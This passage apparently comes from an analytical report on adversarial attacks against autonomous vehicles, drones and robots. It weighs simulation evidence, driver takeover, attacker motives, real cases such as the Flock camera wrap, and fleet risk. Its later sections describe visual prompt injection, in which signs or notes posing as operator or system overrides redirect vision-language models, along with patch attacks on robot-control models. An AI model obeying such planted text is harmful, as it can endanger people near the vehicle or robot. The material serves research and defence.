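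The tracker that protects the car from a hidden stop sign protects it much less from the steering attack. That attack has to push the car out of its lane before the patch ends, because a working lane detector will then steer the car back. Whether the car hits anything depends on the traffic. But the attack is consistent with the Tencent test, in which a few stickers led a real Tesla into the oncoming lane. Together, these two results are a stronger reason for concern about whole vehicles than the stop-sign attacks, which have received more attention.

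### How few studies test the whole vehicle

Shen and colleagues reviewed 53 papers on attacks and defences for the AI in self-driving cars, nearly all from 2017 to 2021. Of the 63 attacks and defences they catalogued, only 16 (25.4%) were tested on a whole system, either in simulation or on a real vehicle. For camera-based object detection, the most popular subject, the share was 7.4%. Comparable reviews found that all attack studies on drones and 94% of those on speech recognition had tested the complete system. Shen and colleagues suggest that cost explains part of the difference. A research vehicle costs about $250,000, a test needs a closed site, and a successful attack may wreck the car.

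They also ran stop sign tests a year before the study by Wang and colleagues. They simulated three attacks at five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, in three kinds of weather and three kinds of light. All three attacks did well against the detector alone, but two never caused a violation, and the third, ShapeShifter, caused violations only at 10 mph.

Braking distance explains both this result and the seemingly opposite 2023 result, in which higher speeds helped the attacker. ShapeShifter hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres. At 10 mph, a car needs less than 2 metres to brake hard and takes over two seconds to cover the last 10, so the tracker has time to delete the sign before the car has to brake. At 30 mph, the braking distance is more than 10 metres, so the car has to brake before it reaches that range. The redesigned patterns worked farther out, where a faster car decides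 whether to stop. No speed is safe in general, because an attack is most dangerous when its working range matches the distance at which the car has to decide.

Shen and colleagues checked their simulator by comparing stop sign detections in it with those from 20 real drives, and found an average correlation of 0.75. This supports the simulated detections, but it doesn't test whether the simulated car brakes and steers as a real one would. The two sets of stop sign simulations also aren't independent, because several researchers, most of them at the University of California, Irvine, worked on both. Some of them also worked on the road-patch attack. Much of the evidence on whole vehicles, for either view, therefore comes from one group and depends on its choice of simulator.

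In a 2025 survey, Zhang, Luo and colleagues examined what conditions each attack must meet for a sensor error to affect the wheels or brakes. They concluded that many attacks must sustain an error over consecutive frames and place it close to the vehicle, where errors are hardest to produce. They based these judgements on mapping each error's path by hand, and ran only small demonstrations. Fifteen specialists checked some of the maps and mostly found them correct, but only 53% approved of how the maps represented uncertainty.

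Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that a simulated pipeline may also mislead if it omits a real system's ordinary error handling. Some attacks try to make a car mispredict where another vehicle will go. Apollo uses the type of neural predictor that those attacks exploit, but only when the other vehicle is close and the road has no clear lane markings. It may not predict the movement of stationary objects at all, in which case it would not be vulnerable to an attack that makes a parked car seem about to pull out, which one team demonstrated on a simpler system.

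Zhang, Luo and colleagues also distinguish between direct and indirect effects on driving. A car that fails to detect an obstacle in its path may hit it, while a car that fails to detect a stop sign breaks a traffic rule and crashes only if someone else is crossing. The study gives no way to convert its 70% violation rate into a crash rate.

Researchers still publish component-level results under titles about vehicle safety. In *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, Liao, Yan and colleagues (2025) simulated electromagnetic interference that puts coloured strips across camera images. They applied it to 10,000 traffic photographs and scored three models on two tasks. In daytime pictures, severe interference cut one model's object detection score from 0.796 to 0.283, but its score for finding the drivable road surface fell only from 0.906 to 0.790. Scores on separate photographs can't show whether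 a planner that receives the road's position but not most of the vehicles on it would behave very badly or brake.

### The driver as a safeguard

Tesla dismissed Tencent's lane-sticker attack by arguing that the driver could intervene. That requires the driver to notice that something is wrong, understand that the car will not handle it, and act before the car reaches the line or leaves the lane.

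Zhang, Chen and Xiong surveyed 100 American car owners online to examine whether drivers notice and understand these attacks. The participants saw pictures of a clean and an altered stop sign, and of a road with and without the dirty patch. They then watched an 11-second video of a simulated car under one of the two attacks. They easily told the altered pictures from the clean ones, but tended to think the car's software would handle the attacks, especially the dirty patch.

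In the stop sign video, the car failed to recognise the sign and drove past it. Of the 57 people who watched, 54 wrote that the car had stopped at the sign, and only three mentioned that someone had tampered with it. When asked what information would help a driver take over safely, 25 gave answers suggesting they saw no reason for anyone to take over. Zhang, Chen and Xiong think that overshooting a stop sign may be too common among human drivers to stand out. They also acknowledge that the sign's size and angle in the video may have made the alteration hard to see.

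The road-patch video ended in a collision, so the error was easier to notice. Of the 43 people who watched it, 28 blamed some fault in the software, but several mistook the patch for ice. On average, viewers of either video did not believe they had seen an attack.

However, a supervising driver can intervene without recognising the attack. They only need to see the stop sign, which people can still read, and notice that the car is not slowing down. But they can't notice this until the car should already be braking. If a car at 30 mph normally starts a gentle stop 26 metres from the line, the driver must begin braking hard by 15 metres to stop in time, which leaves about 0.85 seconds to react. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds would start braking 6 metres before the line and stop about 9 metres past it. Someone who already distrusts the car can brake sooner, and even late braking reduces the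 speed of a collision. In the steering example, the car reaches the edge of its lane after 1.3 seconds, and the driver has no sign to warn them.

Many participants wanted the car to warn them, including 34 of the 43 who saw the road-patch video. A warning would help if the software could detect that its lane estimate had become unreliable. It is less promising when an attack hides a stop sign from the detector, because the car can't warn about a missed sign unless it can compare the detector's output with another source, such as a map.

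The survey doesn't show how quickly people would actually take over. The participants watched short clips on a screen without having to brake or steer, and 88 had never driven an autonomous vehicle. Zhang, Chen and Xiong suggest repeating the study in a driving simulator. The existing results give little reason to treat the driver as a dependable safeguard, but they also don't show how often an attentive driver would prevent a crash.

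## Who would carry out such an attack, and has anyone?

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a malicious attack on a vehicle using a computed pattern. Researchers and security companies carried out the known attacks on cars. Other people have deliberately interfered with driverless cars using ordinary objects, and hobbyists have tried computed patterns on surveillance cameras outside the laboratory.

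Gilmer and colleagues asked why an attacker would not simply knock over a road sign. The answer depends on the attacker. A computed pattern may be easier to deny, repeat or aim at a particular target than knocking over a sign, and it may affect machines without people noticing.

### What each kind of attacker would gain

A vandal who wants to break something gains almost nothing from an adversarial pattern, and protesters gain little more. In July 2023 a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise robotaxis, which then stopped until someone removed the cone. The method was easy to repeat on any car in either fleet, and it worked only on driverless cars, since a human driver would have got out and moved the cone. The protesters wanted publicity, so they had no use for deniability. A saboteur trying to make driverless cars look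 unsafe would have more use for it, because a car that runs a stop sign for no visible reason looks defective.

Thieves can stop a driverless delivery vehicle by standing in front of it, so an adversarial pattern would help them only if they wanted the vehicle to go somewhere else.

An extortionist has to convince a company that the attack works and that they can repeat it. A pattern that fooled a whole fleet would be a serious threat, but demonstrating it would give the company an example to study and train against. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) points out that an attack can lose its value when the model changes, and that even retraining every three months makes attacks less useful. An extortionist with the necessary skills would probably do better to break into the company's servers.

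A rival manufacturer could make full use of an adversarial pattern. It has the expertise, can buy the other company's cars to practise on, and could look for a pattern that affects those cars but not its own. The resulting errors would look like ordinary software faults. But if the manufacturer were caught, it could face criminal charges, and a crash might put customers off all driverless cars, including its own.

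Terrorists usually want to be sure of causing casualties and to get public credit. An adversarial pattern that may not work offers neither, and driving a vehicle into a crowd takes no knowledge of neural networks. An assassin might want a death to look like a software failure, but the pattern would have to work on a specific car during a specific journey. The four-car study suggests that such reliability is hard to achieve without access to the car's perception model.

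Armed forces have a much better reason to try. Camouflage is a normal part of war, so they don't need deniability. They may also be able to study captured equipment until their attack is close to white-box, and hiding a single aircraft could justify a large research effort. But nets and decoys already serve the same purpose and can fool people as well, so a pattern that fools only machines is most useful against a weapon that selects its target without a person watching the images.

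People avoiding surveillance have the clearest motive to use computed patterns, mainly because a pattern could confuse a camera without looking unusual to people. A driver can defeat a number-plate camera by covering the plate, but a police officer will notice. These people have no reason, however, to make anyone's car crash.

### Leading a car away instead of crashing it

*Beyond Crash* describes three hypothetical targets for its route-diverting attack: a robotaxi passenger in an unfamiliar city, a vehicle carrying cash, and a politically sensitive vehicle that someone wants to divert unnoticed.

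The attacker drives about 12 metres ahead of the target with a screen on the back of their vehicle. The screen shows patterns computed to make the target steer left, steer right or go straight. A rear-facing camera films the target's response, and a program changes the pattern if the target drifts from the attacker's route. This feedback is the main difference from a sticker, which can't adjust when a car reacts unexpectedly.

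In simulation, the attack led the target to the chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes against each of two driving models. Across both models, success fell from 25 of 26 attempts on routes with one junction to 23 of 26 with two and 20 of 26 with three. If each junction carried the same independent risk of failure, the 77% success rate over three junctions would fall to about 42% over ten. This estimate is rough because some of the failures were simulator crashes.

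The diverted car mostly drove normally. It obeyed all seven red lights and braked hard less often than an unattacked car on the same routes. It violated two of five stop signs, both times because it stopped behind the attacker's vehicle and didn't stop again at the line. An attack like this might cause no collision for anyone to investigate.

The physical evidence is much weaker than the evidence from simulations. The team used small model cars indoors, with a phone as the screen. The target car was programmed to go straight, so the test showed that the patterns could steer it, but not that they could override a planned journey. The simulated models also relied mainly on a front camera. In most tests the attacker had the model's weights, and the black-box test covered only four routes and closely related versions of one model.

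An attack on a real robotaxi would face further obstacles. The operator can compare the car's position with the planned route, and a passenger can follow the trip on a phone. The attacker also has to stay directly in front of the car at every junction. Closing a road with cones and a detour sign could also divert the car, but it would divert everyone else too. The screen has the advantage of targeting one vehicle, so *Beyond Crash* answers the fallen stop sign argument better than most attacks on signs do. But nobody has yet shown that the attack works on a full-sized car.

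### What attackers of other systems do

Criminals have tried to evade machine-learning systems on the internet for years, so their habits are some evidence of what attackers prefer. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers, some of which detect company logos, so it partly resembles a car's vision system.

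In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages. Two members of the team went through about 4,600 of them until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples, then examined the tricks each one used. The most common were an altered style of company name (25 pages), a blurred logo (23) and cropping (20). Sixteen pages omitted the company name. Phishers have used such tricks for decades, and none of them requires calculations against the model.

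However, the sample contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. If an adversarial page had made the detector confidently wrong, nobody would have sent it for review. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell for certain whether an attacker computed a change or guessed it without asking the attacker. When they presented the work in 2023, they ended by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

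Their explanation is that an attacker will choose the cheapest method that works. Computing may be a small part of the cost. They quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said the expensive part is building a tool that can produce many different attacks without leaving an obvious signature.

A 2021 competition showed that the number of queries can be a misleading measure of the effort an attack takes. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they got past seven detectors. The winning team of two used 320 queries and took 42 days, while a person working alone got the same perfect score in 12 days with 608 queries. Both relied on their knowledge of web pages. Studies of attacks on cars rarely report human effort, although it would matter to an attacker choosing between computing an adversarial sticker for a road sign and sawing the sign down.

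Simple tricks still work on newer filters. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found more than a million phishing emails with harmless text hidden in them to get past filters, some of which use AI. The attackers used language models to produce the emails in bulk, but the method itself is old.

Evidence from phishing applies only partly to roads. A phisher can send thousands of variations and keep whatever gets through, so guessing takes little effort. Someone altering road signs has to make each attempt in public, and so has more reason to work out a pattern in advance. But McAfee's strip of black tape suggests that guesswork may be enough on roads too.

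### The nearest cases

Several real events resemble a physical adversarial attack on a vehicle in some respects but not in others.

| Case | Who did it | Computed pattern? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cones on robotaxis, 2023 | Protesters | No | The cars stopped, with no evidence that they misread the scene |
| Roadside objects, 2022 | Researchers | No | The planner was too cautious |
| Tyres on Russian bombers | Armed forces | None known | Image matching may have failed, but the effect is unknown |
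| Patterned car wrap, 2026 | A security researcher | Yes | A surveillance camera did not register a car |

In 2022, a team at the University of California, Irvine, led by Ziwen Wan, found that ordinary objects at the side of the road, such as cardboard boxes and bicycles, could make open-source driving software stop and stay stopped. The software detected the objects correctly but responded too cautiously. This was an experiment on research software, not an incident, but it shows that an attacker may not need to fool a car's perception. Anyone could leave a box by the road, and it would be hard to prove that they meant to stop a car.

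The closest known case from a war is Russia's placing of car tyres across the wings of its bombers, seen in satellite pictures from 2023. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from drones. In 2024 the chief technology officer of US Central Command said instead that tyres make it harder for computer vision to recognise a plane. If she was right, this was a physical adversarial attack by an enemy with a strong motive. But it was crude, and nobody has shown that the Russians computed where to put the tyres or that a missile missed because of them.

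At the Def Con hacking conference in August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen drove a 2009 Toyota Yaris wrapped in a computed pattern past a roadside camera sold by Flock Safety. The company's cameras read number plates and also identify vehicles by features such as make, colour and damage. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota*, Swearingen had run about 31 million tests beforehand. The camera recorded the Yaris but apparently did not classify it as a car.

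A more detailed account weakens the result considerably. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes tests with Donut Media, a motoring channel. The camera was over 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. Swearingen said the camera saves no picture if its confidence is below 75%, so the team aimed to get below that figure. With only the bodywork wrapped, the camera still detected the car, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. It failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

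The wrap would also make the car memorable to anyone who saw it, but people avoiding surveillance most want to go unnoticed. Raff and colleagues make the same objection to a hat with a printed patch that hides the wearer from face recognition, because people who see an obvious patch can tell that the wearer has something to hide. A transparent license plate sticker by the journalist Benn Jordan is more practical in this respect because, according to Carscoops, people can still read the plate while the software struggles to.

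These tests were public demonstrations by people who wanted to expose or avoid surveillance, and nobody was trying to cause an accident. They show that people outside universities will work hard on computed patterns if they care enough about the result. *Fighting Flock* (Schappert, 2026) reports that motorists who dislike the cameras are also experimenting with cruder methods, including physical barriers.

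A driver who wanted only privacy could in principle create a hiding attack by accident, because a wrap that stops one detector from recognising a car might also affect the detectors in other vehicles. Nobody appears to have tested this. The wrap on the Yaris did poorly even against the camera it was designed for, and a vehicle with lidar or radar would have other ways to detect the car.

### How much an absence of incidents proves

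There are few public reports of attacks on AI systems of any kind. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They found no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples. Raff and colleagues later reviewed supposed real-world attacks and concluded that many either were not malicious or took place only in research settings.

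Attacks on other kinds of AI system do happen. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) lists 32 security incidents drawn from earlier and new reports. *Position* (2024), a proposal for classifying such incidents, gives malicious software components and bypassed malware detectors as examples. But none of this work was a systematic search for attacks on vehicles, so it could have missed a case that received little attention.

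The value of a clean record depends on how likely an attack would be to appear in it. Suppose that attacks happen at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, and that a share $r$ of them is recognised and made public. The chance of seeing no reported attack in $T$ years is

$$P(\text{none reported})=e^{-\lambda rT}.$$

This chance falls below 5% once $\lambda$ exceeds about $3/(rT)$. For five years without a report, that limit is 0.6 attacks a year if every attack becomes public, and 6 a year if only one in ten does.

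For minor attacks, $r$ is probably low. A car that misses a sign because of a sticker behaves just like one that misses it because of a software fault. Someone can also remove a projection or sticker before anyone looks for it, and witnesses may not notice the tampering, as the survey by Zhang, Chen and Xiong suggested. Companies also disclose little. Grosse and colleagues found that published accounts of incidents leave out so much about the company and its system that the attacker's motives are hard to investigate.

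An attack that caused a fatal crash would be more likely to be discovered. Investigators would examine the site, and the car's own cameras might have recorded the pattern. If so, investigators could run the same model on the footage with and without the altered area. They might still struggle to prove intent if the pattern looked like graffiti. Still, the lack of reported attacks is stronger evidence against attacks that killed someone than against attacks that caused a wrong speed reading or a missed turn.

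Driverless services were small until recently, so their early years are little guide to how often people will attack large fleets. Cars with driver assistance have been common for much longer, and a piece of tape could fool some older Teslas. Nobody is known to have exploited this, which suggests that few people wanted to, perhaps because an attentive driver would often have made the attack pointless. This is weaker evidence about driverless cars, where an attack could achieve more.

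Limited access to the systems has probably held attackers back too. Raff and colleagues describe how researchers fooled a commercial antivirus program after studying a copy, which they could get because the maker sold it to home users. An attacker can likewise buy an ordinary car and test patterns on it in private. Robotaxis are harder to practise on because the operator keeps the vehicles and can monitor them.

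In 2019 Steve Povolny of McAfee, who had worked on altered signs himself, estimated that real attacks were "a good decade out". That would mean 2029 or later, which is consistent with the lack of a confirmed attack by October 2026. In 2020 the research firm Gartner predicted that 30% of cyberattacks by 2022 would involve adversarial examples, stolen models or corrupted training data. Apruzzese and colleagues, who quote this prediction, found nothing to suggest a share anywhere near that.

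A sceptic can take Povolny's estimate as a reason to spend money on more common threats first. But if a defence takes ten years to design and reach most cars, a manufacturer who believed the estimate should have started work on one in 2019.

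## Do driverless fleets, drones and language-reading robots change the risk?

Most of the reassuring results come from tests on cars that have a driver and a vision model that only has to recognise a road sign. Robotaxis have no driver, and some experimental drones and robots use models that can read to make decisions. Supporters of the critical-threat view can therefore argue that failed attacks on cars from 2023 and 2024 are no longer reassuring. They are largely right about models that read, because the newer attacks don't depend on the kind of pattern that failed. There is much less evidence on robotaxis, since outsiders appear to have published almost no attack tests on them.

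### Signs that a model obeys

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and replies in text. A control program can use it to choose a vehicle's next action, carrying out replies such as "brake" or "turn left". The model also reads any writing in the picture, which makes visual prompt injection possible. In this attack, the camera works normally and the model reads the words correctly, but it treats them as an instruction. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a fault of authority, because something in the robot's surroundings can change its task.

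Holding up a sign doesn't always work. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, show a street scene in which the model correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign reading "Proceed". When they changed the sign's colours and kept the word, the model told the car to go. Their method therefore searches for wording and appearance together. A second language model suggests short phrases, learns which ones worked on the target, and suggests more. A program then tries combinations of phrase, letter colour and background colour, and concentrates on the ones that work best. It looks for the sign that solves

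$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(p,\,g(I_i,\pi))=y_i^{t}\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is one choice of phrase and colours, and $g$ pastes that sign into picture $I_i$. The model $f$ receives the picture with its usual instructions $p$, and $y_i^t$ is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 when the model's answer matches $y_i^t$ and 0 otherwise, so the best sign is the one that works on the most pictures. This search needs only the model's answers, whereas the sticker attack on stop signs, which also averaged over many views, needed the network's weights. The search also assumes that the attacker knows the instructions $p$, which the maker of a commercial product might keep secret.

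Burbano and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, a smaller model with openly available weights. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first three rows show results for pictures that were not used to design the signs.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing a roof to land on | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
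| Drone looking for a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Car choosing a manoeuvre | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small robotic vehicle, sign on another vehicle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small robotic vehicle, sign nearby | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The drone pictures came from a simulator, and the car pictures from a public collection of street photographs. Only the last two rows involve a printed sign and a real camera. The small vehicle filmed the sign indoors, and the model decided from each frame whether to continue or stop. InternVL often gave the attacker's answer even with no sign present, so its figures overstate what the sign achieved. In the car test, for example, the sign added only 18 percentage points.

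Press accounts reported a success rate of 68.1% for the drone landings. The paper's results table gives 72.75% for the pictures used in designing the sign, although a later passage gives 68.1%. The press also reported 81.8% for DriveLM, a research system that drives by answering a chain of questions about its surroundings. That figure matches the paper, but Burbano and colleagues put DriveLM's questions to general-purpose models, so the 81.8% is GPT-4o's rate on still photographs.

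The 92% figure comes from simulated flights in which a drone had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. Without a sign, it always chose the clear roof. When the debris-covered roof had a sign reading "Safe to land", the drone chose that roof in 92% of runs. This is better evidence than the photographs, because the attack had to work while the height, angle and light changed as the drone moved, and the outcome was where the drone landed.

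The models' explanations show why a car's usual filters would help little here. In the small-vehicle test, GPT-4o recognised the sign and noted that driving forward might cause a collision, but still told the vehicle to proceed, explaining that the sign suggested it was safe. A tracker can discard detections that flicker from frame to frame, but it would not filter out a legible sign that reads the same in every frame.

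### How a note differs from a patch

A note is an ordinary sentence that takes almost no expertise to write, unlike an adversarial patch, which must be computed against a model. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested 20 unoptimised notes in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*. They photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, with a printed note below the baskets, and asked three models to plan how a robot arm should put a piece of fruit in the blue basket.

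The notes produced the intended result in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. A neutral note reading "Have a nice day!" never produced it. Notes that looked like ordinary labels, such as one calling a basket the default for fruit, failed every time. Notes written as if they came from the system, an operator or a safety protocol succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command the robot had received.

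A more detailed command didn't protect the robot. Gemini followed the notes in 41.2% of trials when the command spelled out the whole sorting rule, compared with 21.3% when the command named only the blue basket. Samarakoon and colleagues think this is because the note can alter a rule once the command states it.

Some notes worked on all three models. One disguised as an operator's override succeeded in 80% of trials on average, and one forbidding the blue basket in 67%. Others worked on only one model. A note asking for a carrot instead always fooled Gemini under two of the three commands, but never fooled GPT-4o or Qwen. These results are the best evidence in these studies that visual prompt injection can work across models, though whether it does depends on the note. *CHAI* can't settle this question, because it uses "transferability" to mean success on new pictures, not on new models.

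It isn't clear why Qwen resisted so well. Samarakoon and colleagues attribute its resistance to inattention, and write that Qwen obeyed every note it mentioned. But they also report that Qwen explicitly rejected the note in 20.2% of the failed attacks against it, which contradicts the second claim. If inattention is the main reason, a larger or more prominent note might work better.

Burbano and colleagues also tried an ordinary adversarial patch on the landing task. They computed it with full access to a third model, LLaVA, and it succeeded in 10% of cases when it covered 5.5% of the picture and in 40% when it covered 64%. The comparison with their signs is loose because the signs were tested on different models, but it suggests that a patch works poorly against a system that reasons in words.

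People can read an attacker's sign too, and a passer-by might take it down. Burbano and colleagues got the same "turn left" answer with signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, which fewer passers-by would understand.

The argument that an attacker would simply knock over the stop sign is much weaker for these models, because attacking them can be as simple as writing a note. A vandal might well do that, even if they wouldn't spend weeks computing a pattern.

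### Do such models drive anything?

GPT-4o doesn't drive commercial cars, and models newer than this 2024 one may handle signs better or worse. Burbano and colleagues say some commercial controllers let users install general-purpose models, but they leave open whether training a model for driving or to resist attacks would reduce the problem. The trials by Samarakoon and colleagues are further from real use, since the models only produced plans from photographs and no robot arm moved.

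The gap between these models and commercial cars is narrowing. In December 2025 Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, described a driving model with two main parts. One combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. The other, which Waymo trained with the help of Google's Gemini, interprets rare and complicated scenes from the cameras, and can probably read signs. But it works alongside other sensors and software, and nobody appears to have published a test of whether writing in the street can redirect it. The GPT-4o results are a good reason to run that test, but they can't be used to estimate its outcome.

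A car maker can't easily avoid the problem by building cars that ignore text, because roadworks and temporary diversions depend on written signs. Burbano and colleagues point out that driverless cars already struggle with road workers who direct traffic using signs. Training cars to follow these workers more reliably may also make them more likely to follow an impostor.

### Robots that turn pictures into movements

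A vision-language-action model takes camera pictures and an instruction such as "pick up the cup" and produces the arm's movements directly, without writing an answer first. Another program therefore has no written plan to check before the arm moves.

Liu and colleagues list 58 attacks, up to 15 August 2026, on robots and vehicles that use such models or related ones. Half involve cameras or other sensors. They warn that real-world tests of these sensor attacks are still weaker than digital ones, and that the number of papers on a weakness doesn't measure its danger. Of the 2026 attacks they list as physically tested, two use printed patches.

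Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, make patches that look like normal pictures. They start from a harmless image, which an image generator alters in small steps. Each step pushes the robot towards an action the attacker has chosen, while the generator keeps the picture looking natural. They printed one of these patches and placed it in view of a Franka arm, a common research robot, which had to put a slice of bread in a basket.

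The arm finished the task without the patch, but with the patch in view it moved to the attacker's chosen position and stayed there. It resumed when the team removed the patch and froze again when they put it back. The team also reports making the arm move forward when it shouldn't. Freezing would mostly be a nuisance, but an unexpected forward movement could injure someone standing close by.

This demonstration used one task and a single fixed camera, and Han and colleagues report no success rate for the real arm. Their headline range of 79.3% to 100% comes from simulation. Even the robots in the column labeled "physical" were simulated. The label means that the patches were computed on a model trained on real-world data.

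They also count every uncompleted task as a successful attack. One target model, OpenVLA, failed 23.5% of its tasks with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless picture in the same place, so some of the 79.3% would have failed anyway. The evidence is stronger for a second model, $\pi_0$-FAST, which failed 20.8% of its tasks with the harmless picture and all of them with the adversarial one.

A practical obstacle to the black-box version of the attack is that the attacker has to submit many pictures to the model and observe the actions it chooses. The standard search uses 100 rounds of 2,048 queries, or 204,800 queries for one patch. At one query a second, that would take more than two days. Someone who owns the same robot could run the search at home, but a visitor to a warehouse could not run it there unnoticed. With a sixteenth of the queries, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 49%.

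*VLAGuard* (2026), which also proposes a defence, describes the other patch attack. The patch diverts the model's attention from the parts of the scene that matter for the task. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists 2,000 real-world trials for the study, far more than Han and colleagues report, but gives no success rate. The survey's labels are also not always accurate. It lists the study by Samarakoon and colleagues as a test on a real robot, but the models in that study were tested only on photographs.

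Secrecy may protect these robots less than it protects cars. A company that builds on an openly released model such as OpenVLA gives attackers a close copy to practise on. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) describes a printed pattern designed to transfer between robot models. The attacker places the same print under whichever object they want the robot to mishandle, without recomputing the pattern. If such patterns transfer reliably to real machines, the main reason attacks have a low success rate on commercial cars would not apply to robots. Physical access would still limit attackers, since most of these robots work indoors, where a stranger can't easily leave a print on the table.

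### Stripes and paired cameras

Drones and ground robots often judge distance with two cameras side by side, as people do with two eyes. A nearby object appears in noticeably different places in the two pictures, and a distant one in almost the same place. If the cameras are a distance $B$ apart and have focal length $f$, an object that shifts by $d$ pixels between the pictures is at a distance of

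$$Z=\frac{fB}{d}.$$

To measure $d$, the software has to find the same point in both pictures. A row of identical stripes makes this difficult. If $f$ is 1,000 pixels, the cameras are 12 centimetres apart and the object is 12 metres away, the true shift is 10 pixels. If the stripes repeat every 5 pixels and the software matches a stripe with one of its neighbours, it measures either 15 pixels, which puts the object at 8 metres, or 5 pixels, which puts it at 24 metres.

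The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this ambiguity. A team led by Sara Rampazzi, working with two Japanese universities, found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In a driving test, the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. A small pattern in the right place made the perception system of the car behind underestimate the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger a response such as braking.

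This attack avoids the problem that made most of the patterns fail in the four-car tests. The weakness is in how the software matches two pictures, so an attacker may not need to know which model a vehicle uses. Fences and other objects with regular patterns can also cause the same confusion by accident. Rampazzi argues that this makes the weakness a safety problem even without a sophisticated attacker, and she is right that a manufacturer would have reason to fix it regardless.

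It is less clear how often the attack works, because the university's account gives no success rates or distances. The team is due to present the full study in November 2026. The driving test also showed the less dangerous error, in which a vehicle underestimates the distance to an obstacle and brakes unnecessarily, endangering the traffic behind it. A vehicle that overestimates the distance may hit the obstacle. According to the account, drones and ground robots could have the same fault, but it describes no attack on either. A vehicle that also measures distance with lidar could compare the two readings.

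### What a shared fleet changes

Waymo's recalls show that at least 3,000 driverless vehicles on public roads could have the same software fault at the same time. In May 2025 the company recalled 1,212 robotaxis because their software could let them hit gates and chains. In December 2025 it recalled 3,067 because they might drive past stopped school buses. Neither fault involved an attacker, and Waymo addressed both with software updates. Its fleet is probably larger by now, because it was still expanding to new cities.

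Shared software doesn't make any single car easier to fool. It changes how the failures are distributed. Suppose that an altered sign has a chance $p$ of defeating a given model of car, and that $n$ cars pass it. The expected number of failures is $np$, whether the cars are all different or all the same. The typical deviation from that number is very different:

$$\sigma_{\text{different}}=\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)},\qquad \sigma_{\text{same}}=n\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

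If $p$ is 1 in 15, roughly the rate in the four-car study, about 7 failures are expected among 100 cars, whether they run unrelated models or are identical. With unrelated models, the number will usually be within 2 or 3 of that. If the cars are identical, the sign will most likely fool none of them, but 1 time in 15 it will fool them all. Real fleets fall between these extremes because light and viewing angle differ from one pass to the next. Two patterns worked on every run against Car 2, which suggests that the all-or-nothing case is plausible.

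When a fleet's cars share a model, an attacker can try many signs and keep the one that works. Each copy of that sign still affects only the cars that pass it, so a weakness shared by 3,000 vehicles does not endanger all of them at once. A shared model could make the first incident larger, but it also gives the operator a better chance of preventing another. The operator can notice that several of its cars have made the same mistake at the same junction and, once it has a fix, send it to the whole fleet.

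Remote assistance replaces only part of what a supervising driver does. A Waymo car that needs help to proceed can send its camera views to a person elsewhere, who answers a question or suggests a path but doesn't take over the driving. This helps against attacks that leave a car stationary, such as a box by the roadside or a projected obstacle. The assistant can see that the road is clear, and would probably recognise that a sign ordering the car into a crowd is absurd, but can't remove a traffic cone from the bonnet.

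Remote staff can help clear up after a collision, but they can't prevent one when an attack makes a car misread the road with high confidence. If the car misses a stop sign, nothing triggers a request for help. Even if it did request help, at 30 mph it would travel about 130 metres during a ten-second wait for an answer. A patch that steers a car out of its lane in little more than a second also leaves too little time for remote staff to respond.

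The number of staff also limits how many cars can get help at once. In December 2025, a power cut left traffic lights dark all over San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark lights as four-way stops, but some sent staff a request for confirmation first. The requests piled up, and cars blocked streets while they waited. An attack that confused many cars at once could cause a similar backlog, although the attacker would have to alter a great many junctions to match the power cut's effect.

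## How well defences and redundancy contain the attacks

Remote staff can rarely react in time to these attacks, so a driverless car has to contain them itself. Sceptics think ordinary safety engineering already largely does this, because cars have maps, emergency brakes and several sensors. Those who consider the threat critical reply that engineers designed these safeguards for random faults, not for faults chosen by an attacker.

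Suppose that a camera misses an obstacle with probability $p_C$. The chance that both the camera and the lidar miss it is

$$P(\text{both miss})=p_C\cdot P(\text{lidar misses}\mid\text{camera misses}).$$

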